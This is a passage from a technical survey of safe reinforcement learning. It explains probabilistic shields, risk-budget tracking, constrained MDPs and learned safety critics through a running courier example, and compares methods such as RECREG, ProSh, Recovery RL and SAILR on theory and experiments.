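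This sum leaves out any failure before the first certified action, while the agent is still following the fallback policy. That doesn't matter in the ten-stretch example, because riding slowly is safe. But suppose the first stretch is an icy bridge with an unavoidable 4 per cent risk, and the limits are 1.2 per cent on each of the next four stretches and zero elsewhere. Both conditions of the theorem hold. The courier crosses the bridge, rides fast four times, and has a total accident probability of $1 - 0.96 \times 0.99^4$, or 7.8 per cent. The published proof doesn't account for this case. A designer can repair the guarantee by requiring the sum of the fallback policy's risk at the start and all the limits to be at most $\epsilon$.

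Goodall and Belardinelli suggest two ways to set the limits in advance. For runs of $T$ steps, each limit can be $\epsilon/T$, which again gives the courier 0.5 per cent per stretch and no reward. For runs with no fixed end, the limits can shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as with

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14159…, not a policy. This allows 3.0 per cent on the first stretch but only 0.76 per cent on the second, so the courier can ride fast once.

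A designer who knew that riding fast earned the same reward on every stretch could allot 1.25 per cent of risk to each of the first four, and the courier could then ride fast four times. If riding fast earned a reward only on the last few stretches, the designer would have to allot the risk to those instead. Choosing good limits in advance therefore requires some knowledge of the reward, which the safety-evaluation phase is supposed to ignore.

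### Spending the budget as the run unfolds

In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli use a less cautious rule that keeps track of what is left of the budget. After each step, it subtracts only the immediate risk of the action taken, then adjusts for the fact that the agent has survived. If the budget is $b_t$ and the immediate risk is $p_t$, this gives

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

The formula divides by $1 - p_t$ because the agent will use the remaining budget only if it survives the present step. For a courier who rides fast whenever the shield allows it, the budgets before the first six stretches are 5.00, 4.04, 3.07, 2.09, 1.10 and 0.10 per cent. The shield allows fast riding on the first five stretches and blocks it on the sixth, so the total risk is 4.9 per cent.

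The risk that the shield calculates for each step includes the risk of following the fallback policy later, so subtracting all of it every time would count some dangers more than once. Suppose the last stretch is a bridge with an unavoidable 2 per cent risk, which raises the calculated risk of riding fast earlier to about 3 per cent. Subtracting all of that from the 5 per cent limit after one fast stretch would leave 2 per cent, too little for another. But the courier crosses the bridge only once. Subtracting just the immediate 1 per cent permits three fast stretches, and the total risk, including the bridge, is again 4.9 per cent.

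Goodall and Belardinelli give no theorem for this rule, and a policy that follows it can exceed the risk budget when chance decides where the agent goes next. Suppose a coin toss at the depot sends the courier either to a bridge with an unavoidable 9.8 per cent risk or to the usual safe road. Averaged over the toss, the fallback policy has a risk of 4.9 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent budget. The toss itself is harmless, so the rule leaves the budget at 5 per cent on both routes. On the safe road the courier rides fast five times, which brings the risk there to 4.9 per cent, although the possibility of being sent to the bridge has already used almost the whole budget. The overall risk is the average of 9.8 and 4.9 per cent, or about 7.4 per cent.

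The experiments don't settle how much this matters. With known transition probabilities, RECREG met the required level of safety in three of the four environments in one comparison. In the fourth, a media-streaming task, 95.1 per cent of runs were safe when 96 per cent was required. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfall to empirical error, which is plausible because the reported margin of error was 0.9 percentage points. A reliable rule would have to divide the budget among the possible next states, as budget-carrying shields do.

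### Why safe policies no longer combine freely

When no failure is allowed, any combination of safe actions makes a safe policy. But when some risk is allowed, whether the courier can safely take a shortcut in one place may depend on what they would have done elsewhere.

Suppose the depot sends the courier north on half of all days and south on the other half. Each route has a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk, and the limit is 5 per cent overall. A courier who takes only the northern shortcut has an overall risk of 5 per cent, as does one who takes only the southern shortcut, so both policies are safe. A courier who takes the shortcut on both routes acts each day as one of these two policies would, but has an overall risk of 10 per cent.

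Heck and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that a shield can't have both of the main guarantees available for a zero limit. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy alone. In the courier's terms, the argument is short:

- If the shield blocks the northern shortcut, it interferes with the safe policy that takes only that one.
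- If it allows the northern shortcut, it must block the southern one to keep the overall risk within the limit. It then interferes with the safe policy that takes only the southern shortcut.

The shield can't distinguish these policies in time, because on a northern day it never observes what the courier would have done in the south. The designer can only choose which of the two shortcuts to allow, or allow each with some probability. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. They prove that saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many. A designer who chooses between the shortcuts without looking at the reward has to guess which one will be more useful.

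Whether a risk is acceptable can also depend on the risks already taken. In another example from Heck and colleagues, a run ends with an unavoidable 10 per cent risk, and the agent first has two chances to take a further 10 per cent risk. With an overall limit of 20 per cent, taking either one is acceptable because the total is 19 per cent, but taking both exceeds the limit, at 27.1 per cent. At the second chance, the agent is in the same state whether or not it took the first risk, but the second risk is acceptable only if it did not.

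Many practical shields ignore the past. A *δ-shield* compares the lowest risk achievable after an action with the lowest risk achievable from the present state, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. A shield that lets this risk double would allow both optional gambles in this example, since each raises it from 10 to 19 per cent. But an agent that takes both exceeds the limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that δ-shields do not guarantee any particular level of safety.

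### Policies that depend on chance

A shield for arbitrary policies may need memory, but an optimal policy can often use randomness instead of memory. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a classic result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. In a finite constrained MDP with a limit on expected harm, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random.

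The proof works with visit frequencies. Let $y(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If reward and harm have the same discount factor, the best policy solves

$$\max_{y \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\, d(s,a) \le c,$$

together with a balance equation for each state:

$$\sum_{a} y(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, y(s',a'),$$

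where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The balance equations say that the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing $y(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ there.

This is a *linear programme*, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. Such a problem has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. Without the limit on harm, every corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. The limit cuts through this region and can create new corners, where the policy mixes two actions in one state. Because the limit applies to a single sum over all states, allowing more harm in one state means allowing less in another, and a fixed set of permitted actions can't represent this trade-off.

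In the ten-stretch example, the courier can earn the full 5 points in several ways. If they keep count, they can ride fast on the first five stretches, then on the sixth with probability 0.104. If they can't tell the stretches apart, they can ride fast on each one with probability 0.51. A courier who neither keeps count nor randomises must ride fast on every stretch or on none, which either breaks the limit or earns nothing.

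### Why the best choice may depend on the starting point

In ordinary MDPs, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it may reach later. This is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, and it lets algorithms work out the best action state by state. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the principle can fail when a constraint limits how often, on average, the agent visits certain states.

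Haviv's example needs an environment that can settle permanently into one of several parts. Suppose a coin toss permanently assigns the courier to the hills or the valley. In the hills, 20 per cent of their rides will be on ice whatever they do. In the valley, they can choose a well-paid route with ice on 10 per cent of rides or a poorly paid route with no ice. Averaged over both assignments, at most 12 per cent of rides may be on ice.

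Calculated from the start, always taking the well-paid route breaks the limit, because the average chance of ice is $0.5 \times (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15$. The best policy therefore takes the ice-free route in the valley at least some of the time. But if the calculation starts after the courier has reached the valley, the well-paid route has ice on only 10 per cent of rides, which is within the limit. Always taking that route is then the best choice, so the policy that was best from the start no longer is.

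Rides in the hills, which this courier will now never make, still affect the choice in the valley. Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose of the limit. An insurer that covers a large fleet may care only about the average over all couriers, but a limit meant to protect each courier makes more sense if it applies to every run separately. Haviv notes that constraints on individual runs do not have this problem. In this example, however, no policy could meet a 12 per cent limit on every run, because the risk in the hills always exceeds it.

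*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) argues that the principle still holds if the limit can change along the way. The policy that is best from the start remains best at each later state, but for a problem with a different limit. In the valley, the new limit is 4 per cent, because $0.5 \times (0.20 + 0.04) = 0.12$. The courier can then take the well-paid route 40 per cent of the time, as the best policy from the start requires. To choose well state by state, an agent must therefore know both its current state and how much risk it may still take.

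## Carrying the remaining risk budget in the state

If some risk is allowed, an agent can store the amount it may still take as part of its state. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) did this before shields used the idea. Its policy takes the current budget as input and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues goes further by letting the agent set a different budget for each possible next state. A safety measure computed beforehand limits how small each budget can be.

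### How the shield works

The safety-evaluation phase uses interval iteration to compute $\bar\rho(s)$, an upper bound on the smallest achievable probability of failure from state $s$. The reward-seeking phase then takes place in an extended problem:

1. The state becomes a pair $(s,q)$. The number $q$ is the agent's *allowance*, the probability of failure it may still run from here on. At the start, $q$ equals the limit for the whole run.
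2. The agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of two actions.
3. It also assigns a share $\alpha(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. If chance leads to $s'$, this share becomes the new allowance.
4. The average share must not exceed the present allowance, and no share may be lower than the risk bound for its state.

If $v(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$, the two conditions are

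$$\sum_a v(a)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \;\le\; q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \bar\rho(s') \;\text{ for every } s'.$$

A failure state has a risk bound of 1, so its share must be 1. Immediate risk therefore uses up part of the agent's allowance. Suppose the courier has an allowance of 5 per cent and rides a stretch with a 1 per cent chance of an accident. Then $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99\,\alpha$ can be at most 0.05, so $\alpha$, the courier's allowance if they survive, can be at most 4.04 per cent. RECREG's rule for updating the budget gives the same figure.

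The two methods differ when chance decides where the agent goes next. In the earlier coin-toss example at the depot, RECREG's rule left the courier with the full 5 per cent on both routes, so the overall risk exceeded the limit. When the budget is carried in the state, the bridge must receive at least 9.8 per cent, its unavoidable risk, so the safe road can receive at most 0.2 per cent. The average over the two routes is then exactly 5 per cent.

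The allowance also reflects risks the agent has already taken. The earlier example has a 20 per cent limit, two optional 10 per cent gambles and an unavoidable 10 per cent risk at the end. An agent that takes the first gamble has 11.1 per cent left. Taking the second as well would leave 1.2 per cent, which is too little to cover the final 10 per cent risk, so the shield rules it out. An agent that declined the first gamble can still take the second.

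The agent always has at least one permitted choice, because the risk bound is inductive. It can take the action with the lowest average bound over the next states and give each next state a share of the remaining risk budget equal to that state's bound.

### Safety and optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the extended problem meets the overall limit. "Memoryless" here means that the policy looks only at the current pair $(s,q)$. The proof shows that the probability of failing within $n$ steps from $(s,q)$ is never more than $q$:

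- With no steps left, the probability is 0, or 1 if the agent has already failed. In that case its allowance is also 1.
- If the claim holds for $n$ steps, the probability of failing within $n+1$ steps is at most the average share, which is at most $q$.

The proof does not depend on how good the policy is, so the guarantee covers an untrained neural network as well as a trained one.

A second theorem shows that if the risk bound is exact, the best policy in the extended problem is also the best policy for the original problem. For any policy that meets the overall limit, the share for each next state can be set to that policy's own probability of failing from there. These shares satisfy both conditions, so the extended problem includes every safe policy.

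In practice the bound is slightly higher than the true risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the reward approaches the optimum as this gap shrinks to zero, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below the limit. Without this condition, the shield may not exist. For example, if the safest policy's risk and the limit are both exactly 5 per cent, a computed bound of 5.001 per cent leaves no permitted starting state.

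In the ten-stretch example, riding slowly is safe, so the risk bound is zero on every stretch. After five fast stretches, the courier has an allowance of 0.10 per cent, too little for RECREG's shield to permit a sixth. The budget-carrying shield permits a mixture in which the courier rides fast with probability 0.104, which uses up the remaining allowance. The expected reward is

$$\underbrace{1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4}_{4.901} \;+\; 0.99^5 \times 0.104 \;\approx\; 5.00,$$

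the most that any policy within the limit can earn.

Storing the allowance matters more when the agent passes through the same state repeatedly. Suppose the courier rides round the same block for ever and chooses on each lap whether to ride fast, which carries a 1 per cent risk of an accident. Under a policy that depends only on location, the courier must ride fast with the same probability on every lap. If that probability is above zero, an accident will eventually happen, so the courier can stay within the allowance only by never riding fast, and earns nothing. A courier who knows their remaining allowance can ride fast for five laps and slowly from then on.

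These theorems are compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues that no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone. In their setting, the shield cannot know what the agent would have done elsewhere, whereas here the agent has to commit to a plan in advance. In the earlier example of the northern and southern shortcuts, the courier decides before learning the route, and can assign 10 per cent to the north and nothing to the south, or the reverse. Both of these safe policies remain available, but assigning 10 per cent to both shortcuts would break the limit.

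### Experiments with known safety dynamics

A neural network normally has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of permitted mixtures varies with the state and the shares. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have the network output a preferred action, an alternative and the shares. If the preferred action meets the first condition, the agent takes it. If only the alternative does, the program mixes the two, giving the preferred action as much probability as the allowance permits. If neither does, the program uses a weighted average of the permitted mixtures.

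They trained this agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in six environments:

- In two *colour bomb* grid worlds, the agent must reach coloured zones without stepping on bombs. Its moves go astray 10 per cent of the time, and the limit on failure is 5 per cent.
- In two *bridge crossing* grid worlds, it must reach the far side without falling into lava. Its moves go astray 4 per cent of the time, and the limit is 1 per cent.
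- In *media streaming*, it must keep a data buffer from running empty without using the fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps. The limit is 0.1 per cent.
- In *Pacman*, it collects coins while avoiding a ghost, with a limit of 1 per cent.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the four grid worlds, its average reward reached or almost reached the maximum of 1. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly in bridge crossing, where the unshielded agent quickly learned to go straight for the goal while the shielded one had to find a safer route.

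The other two baselines were CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for harm to PPO. Both seemed to learn the safety constraint, but they earned much less reward than the shielded agent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that strict limits make these methods slow to converge. To test this, they raised the limit to 50 per cent and used three training runs per method instead of ten. CPO then found the best policy in one colour bomb world and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either. In harder environments, both methods failed to converge within a million steps, so strict limits can't be the whole explanation.

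The shield also had information that the baselines lacked, because it requires the *safety dynamics*, which are the transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. It does not require the reward or the parts of the environment that affect only reward. In Pacman, the calculation included the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost but ignored the coins. This left more than 100,000 states, and including every combination of coins would have produced vastly more.

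Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, although most shielding methods share it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also carries a budget in the state, but it guards against the highest probability of failure that any adversary the model permits could cause.

### ProSh: learning the risk from experience

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the method to environments with unknown transition probabilities. It limits expected discounted harm instead of the probability of failure, and replaces the computed bound with a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the smallest achievable future harm after each action.

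The agent gives each action a budget $y$, but it does not choose a share for each next state. If $\hat C(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for the action and $\hat C(s')$ is its estimate for the next state, the new allowance is

$$x' = y - \hat C(s,a) + \hat C(s').$$

Each next state's budget is its own unavoidable risk plus the same surplus, $y - \hat C(s,a)$. At the depot, the unavoidable risk averages 4.9 per cent and the budget is 5 per cent, so the surplus is 0.1 percentage points. The bridge gets a budget of 9.9 per cent and the safe road gets 0.1 per cent, which average to 5 per cent.

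This division is safe but can waste part of the budget. The courier has no use for the extra 0.1 per cent on the bridge, and the safe road gets only half of the 0.2 per cent that the 2025 shield could give it. This helps to explain why the optimality theorem for ProSh covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single next state, so there is nothing to divide. For random environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning in which next states extra risk is most useful.

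Before the agent acts, ProSh raises the budget of each action to at least the critic's estimate of its unavoidable harm. If the average budget then exceeds the allowance, ProSh mixes in the action with the lowest estimate, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the allowance. If the allowance is too small even for that action, the agent takes it anyway.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the critic. If $\Delta$ is its largest error for any state and action, and the starting allowance $x_0$ is large enough to cover the estimated unavoidable harm, then

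$$\text{expected discounted harm} \;\le\; x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for harm. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. That is as much as the entire limit in four of the six tasks on which the paper tests ProSh. A designer can start with a smaller allowance to compensate, but it is hard to know how much smaller, because the largest error is unknown and may be considerable early in training.

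The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. They used six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with three training runs per method:

| Task | Harm under ProSh | Reward under ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (run fast within a speed limit) | Always below the limit | Higher than CPO and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper (hop fast within a speed limit) | Always below the limit | Below PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
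| Point Circle and Car Circle (circle inside a boundary) | Below the limit after a few steps | Higher than PPO-Saute, the only other safe method |
| Point Goal and Car Goal (reach a goal past hazards) | Average below the limit, but some variation above it | Below CPO, which was less safe |

PPO-Saute also adds the remaining budget to the state, but it tries to keep every run within the limit, rather than only the average. In the two Goal tasks, it was always safe but earned very little reward. ProSh balanced safety and reward better than the other methods in most of the tasks, but three training runs are too few to show that it is reliably safe.

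### Why a simpler method earned more

In theory, the best policy under the 2025 shield earns at least as much reward as any other policy within the limit. But when Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with RECREG in 2026, RECREG earned more in all four environments. Both methods used the exact transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safe runs | Budget-carrying shield: reward | Budget-carrying shield: safe runs |
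|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb, second version | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

In the last three environments, RECREG was also safer, and its policies were within the limit. The budget-carrying shield therefore permits policies that are at least as good, apart from any effect of rounding the budgets, but the learning algorithm evidently failed to find them.

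Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the shield's larger set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and next states. In the colour bomb world, a RECREG agent chooses among five moves. An agent under the budget-carrying shield must also assign a share to each square where it might end up. With five possible squares and 20 levels for each share, the shares can be assigned in $20^5$, or 3.2 million, ways, although many would break the conditions. Most assignments make little difference to the reward on any one step, so the agent gets little feedback on which are best.

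The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) learns from recorded data and avoids this difficulty by updating the budget with a fixed rule. The agent chooses only an action, as in RECREG, but it can't save risk for the next states where that risk would be most useful.

Other differences between the two methods probably contributed to the result. RECREG learned with a table of action values, which suits small finite environments, while the budget-carrying agent used PPO with neural networks. The comparison also used a version of the shield that rounds budgets to a limited number of levels. Goodall and Belardinelli list a granularity of 20. If the levels were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, they would be 5 percentage points apart, too coarse for a limit of 1 per cent. *Probabilistic Shielding MiniPacman*, a tutorial for the MASA software library, which contains this version of the shield,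 notes that this version needs known safety dynamics.

The starting budget may also have been too strict. Goodall and Belardinelli list a single value for the shield, 1 per cent, although the limits were 4 per cent in media streaming and 5 per cent in bridge crossing. If they used this value everywhere, the shielded agent had a much smaller risk budget than RECREG in these two environments. Its 99.0 per cent safety in media streaming is what a 1 per cent budget would produce. In this version of the task, the agent fails if the buffer empties and loses a point each time it uses the fast setting, so a stricter limit leads to more use of the fast setting and a lower reward. The starting budget can't explain the results in the colour bomb and Pacman worlds, where the limit was 1 per cent.

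RECREG fell below the required safety level once, in media streaming, and the budget-carrying shield did so once, in the colour bomb world. Both shortfalls are close to the reported margins of error, 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. RECREG's budget rule has no safety theorem, so its policy may actually have exceeded the limit. The shield's theorem rules this out if the risk bound and the program are correct, so a shortfall that persisted over many more runs would point to an error in the bound or the program.

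## Learning the safety measure from data

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn what is dangerous from examples during the safety-evaluation phase, and some of those examples must be failures. Learning whether an accident is possible takes far fewer examples than learning how likely it is.

### How many trials an estimate needs

Suppose the courier wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings of a bridge end in a fall. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of $n$ crossings without a fall would be $0.999^n$, which drops to 5 per cent at about $n = 3{,}000$. The courier therefore needs about 3,000 crossings without a fall to be 95 per cent confident. With one fall the requirement rises to about 4,700, and with two to about 6,300. Measuring the rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 falls, or 100,000 crossings.

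This settles one action in one state. A safety measure covers all of them, and Goodall and Belardinelli give a number of visits that is enough for the version of RECREG that learns transition probabilities by counting. For each state and action, it is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^{2} |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ sets the chance that the guarantee fails. For a horizon of 20 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, the part before the logarithm is $(20/0.01)^2 \times 100$, or 400 million. With five actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 9.2, which gives 3.7 billion visits to each of 500 state-action pairs. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a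 rough figure.

The number is large because errors add up along a run. To estimate the 20-step risk to within 0.01, the learner must estimate each set of transition probabilities to within $0.01/20 = 0.0005$, and halving a sampling error takes four times as many samples. The factor of 100 allows for actions that could lead to any of the 100 states. A designer who knew that each action had only five possible outcomes could presumably replace the 100 with 5, but that would still require 20 million visits before the logarithm is included.

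The agents in the paper mostly reached the required level of safety in small environments, though they must have had far less training than the theorem requires. Because the theorem's condition did not hold, their safety was measured as a frequency rather than guaranteed.

### Ruling out an action after one failure

The problem is much easier if no failure is allowed, because a single accident then proves a choice unsafe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a case that has no delayed consequences. Suppose the courier can choose among ten streets, three of which have black ice and a 4 per cent chance of a fall on each ride. The courier picks streets at random and crosses a street off the list after the first fall there. The first fall on an icy street takes 25 rides there on average, so the courier makes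 about 75 rides on ice and falls three times. The safe streets stay on the list because they cause no falls.

Allowing some risk makes it much slower to reject a dangerous street. If a risk of up to 2 per cent were acceptable, one fall would prove little. The paper's test compares each street's record with what two different risks would produce. If the test must reject streets above 2 per cent, but at most one in twenty of those at or below 1 per cent, it needs roughly 800 rides to reject a street just over the limit. A courier who allowed no risk would reject the same street after 50.

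When damage can come later, the algorithm learns the barrier value. It repeatedly tries a random action whose value is still 0, and rules the action out if it causes damage or leads to a state with no permitted actions left. The expected number of trials before it has found every unsafe action is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities and $L$ is the largest number of steps by which damage can lag behind the action. With 100 states, five actions, $\rho = 0.01$ and a lag of 20 steps, this is 6.5 million trials in total. RECREG's bound implies almost 2 trillion. But if the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, barrier learning could need 65 billion.

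Even when the safety measure is learned from data, every action the learner has ruled out is guaranteed to be dangerous. The learner will eventually find all the other dangerous actions too, but there is no way to tell when it has found them all without knowing $\rho$ and $L$. Until then, an action with a value of 0 may be a dangerous one that has not failed yet. The theorem also assumes that a trial can start from any state with any action. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a real trial can't start with a courier halfway through a skid.

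In one experiment, a simulated robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Castellano and colleagues divided its positions, headings and steering choices into 28,224 state-action pairs and ran two million episodes to learn the barrier. They then trained two agents to reach a goal. The agent that avoided actions the barrier ruled out reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent reached it in 49 after 50,000 training episodes. This comparison leaves out the barrier training, which took 40 times as many episodes. The safer agent also kept further from the obstacle than necessary, probably in part because one crash from any point in a grid square rules out that action for the whole square.

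### Training a safety critic on earlier violations

Tables like these are no use when the state is a camera image. A safety critic can generalise from the failures in its training data to new situations. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained one before the agent attempted its task, using data from failures they caused deliberately. For navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to its movements.

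Like the accident variant of the threat function, the critic estimates the probability of an accident, but it discounts later accidents. When the estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to reduce the estimate takes over. The critic and both policies keep learning during the task.

The baseline here is the combination of task policy and recovery policy, so the critic's target changes whenever the task policy does, and the safety measure depends on the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli add that the measure can block actions from which the safest policy could have recovered. A low discount factor gives distant accidents little weight, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, the critic gave high estimates across so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

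Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks and on a physical surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. The score was the number of successes during training plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic but combined safety and reward in one objective, so the results are good evidence that the separation itself helped.

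The main block-lifting experiment used 20,000 recorded transitions to pretrain the critic, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping pretraining reduced performance far more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining.

Recovery RL has no safety theorem, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. The score is an empirical rate that does not give the probability of failure per run and does not count the deliberate failures in the recorded data. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had given a warning, but either it came too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to use it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor.

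### Comparing an action with the fallback policy

A fixed threshold works badly when some danger is unavoidable. Suppose the courier's route ends at a bridge with a 4 per cent risk and the threshold is 3 per cent. Every action before the bridge then fails the check, including a harmless turn into a side street. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present a method called SAILR that looks only at the extra danger:

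$$\text{extra danger} = \big(\text{risk of } a \text{, then the fallback policy}\big) - \big(\text{risk of the fallback policy from the start}\big).$$

For the harmless turn, the bridge adds 4 per cent to both terms, so the turn's extra danger is 0 and the courier can take it. Riding fast across a stretch with a 1 per cent risk has an extra danger of just under 1 percentage point. However, the comparison depends on a good fallback policy. If the fallback itself rides across every icy stretch, riding has an extra danger of 0 and always passes.

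When the extra danger is too large, the fallback policy takes over. The real run continues, but the learner is trained as if it had ended there, with a penalty of 1 and no further reward. This gives the learner a strong incentive to stop proposing blocked actions, so that designers can remove the filter after training, whereas RECREG and Recovery RL keep theirs. Removing the filter is useful if it relies on heavy computation available only during training.

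Wagener and colleagues summarise their guarantees in two bounds. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, $\mu$ the fallback policy and $\pi^{*}$ any policy chosen for comparison. Then

$$V^{\pi^{*}} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^{*}) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{risk}(\hat\pi) \le \text{risk}(\mu) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^{*})$ is the probability that the filter would interrupt $\pi^{*}$, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible score in the penalised problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100. If the filter would interrupt the best safe policy in 1 per cent of runs, the first bound allows a loss of 2 points plus $\varepsilon$. At 50 per cent it allows a loss of 100, so it says nothing.

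The second bound holds without known transition probabilities, and it compares the learned policy with a fallback whose safety the designer may already have tested. But it is weaker than it looks, because the same $\varepsilon$ limits both the shortfall in reward and the excess risk. On a scale of 100, a policy that scores within 0.5 of the best possible is an excellent result, yet the bound allows its risk to exceed the fallback's by 50 percentage points. Limiting the excess to 1 point requires a score within 0.01 of the best, and in a large problem nobody knows the best score.

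The theorem therefore still holds when the safety measure is learned, but designers can rarely check that $\varepsilon$ is small enough for it to be useful. The practical evidence is again an observed rate of unsafe runs. In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard methods, and its final policies could run safely without the filter.

### Learning from hospital records

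Researchers can't deliberately cause failures in intensive care or try treatments just to see what happens, so they have only records of what doctors did. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) therefore look for treatments to avoid, which is easier than finding the best one. They call a patient's state a *dead end* if death is certain whatever the doctors do.

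Their data cover 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. There are 25 possible treatments, made up of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. One neural network, $Q_D$, learns from a signal of $-1$ for death and 0 otherwise. Another, $Q_R$, learns from a signal of $+1$ for recovery. If $Q_D$ were exact, $-Q_D(s,a)$ would be the smallest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy avoids dead ends in proportion to their danger if its probability of choosing each treatment satisfies

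$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

A treatment with at least an 80 per cent chance of leading to death should therefore be chosen at most 20 per cent of the time. This rule is looser than a filter, which would block the treatment altogether.

The theorem requires exact values, but a network trained on limited records can only estimate them. Fatemi and colleagues instead raised a red flag when the median estimate over the 25 treatments crossed a threshold. The thresholds were a 25 per cent risk of death for $Q_D$ and a 75 per cent chance of recovery for $Q_R$. At a true dead end, the risk of death would be 100 per cent and the chance of recovery would be 0. They warn that the flags do not identify dead ends with mathematical precision.

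On patients held out from training, the flags identified more than 12 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. They also marked 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Survivors far outnumbered deaths, so if these percentages apply to the whole test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the 48-hour flags picked out about eight patients who died and five who survived. A doctor who treated such a flag as proof that a patient was beyond help would have been wrong about two times in five.

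Longer-lasting flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died stayed flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors.

Fatemi and colleagues also argue that better treatments were often available, because the treatments that patients received had lower estimated values than the five best of the 25. But those estimates come from the same networks. Doctors also give the most aggressive treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment can look harmful because of who receives it. Fatemi and colleagues leave this question, tests at another hospital and a review by clinicians to later work, and say that the flags should never be used alone to withhold treatment.

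### Oversampling rare accidents in a simulator

A simulator can supply the failures that records lack, and Maeda and colleagues emphasised in 2021 that it can deliberately oversample them. One way is to start many runs in states where an accident is likely. Oversampling doesn't distort the threat function, because the function gives the danger of an action in a given state, regardless of how often the agent reaches that state.

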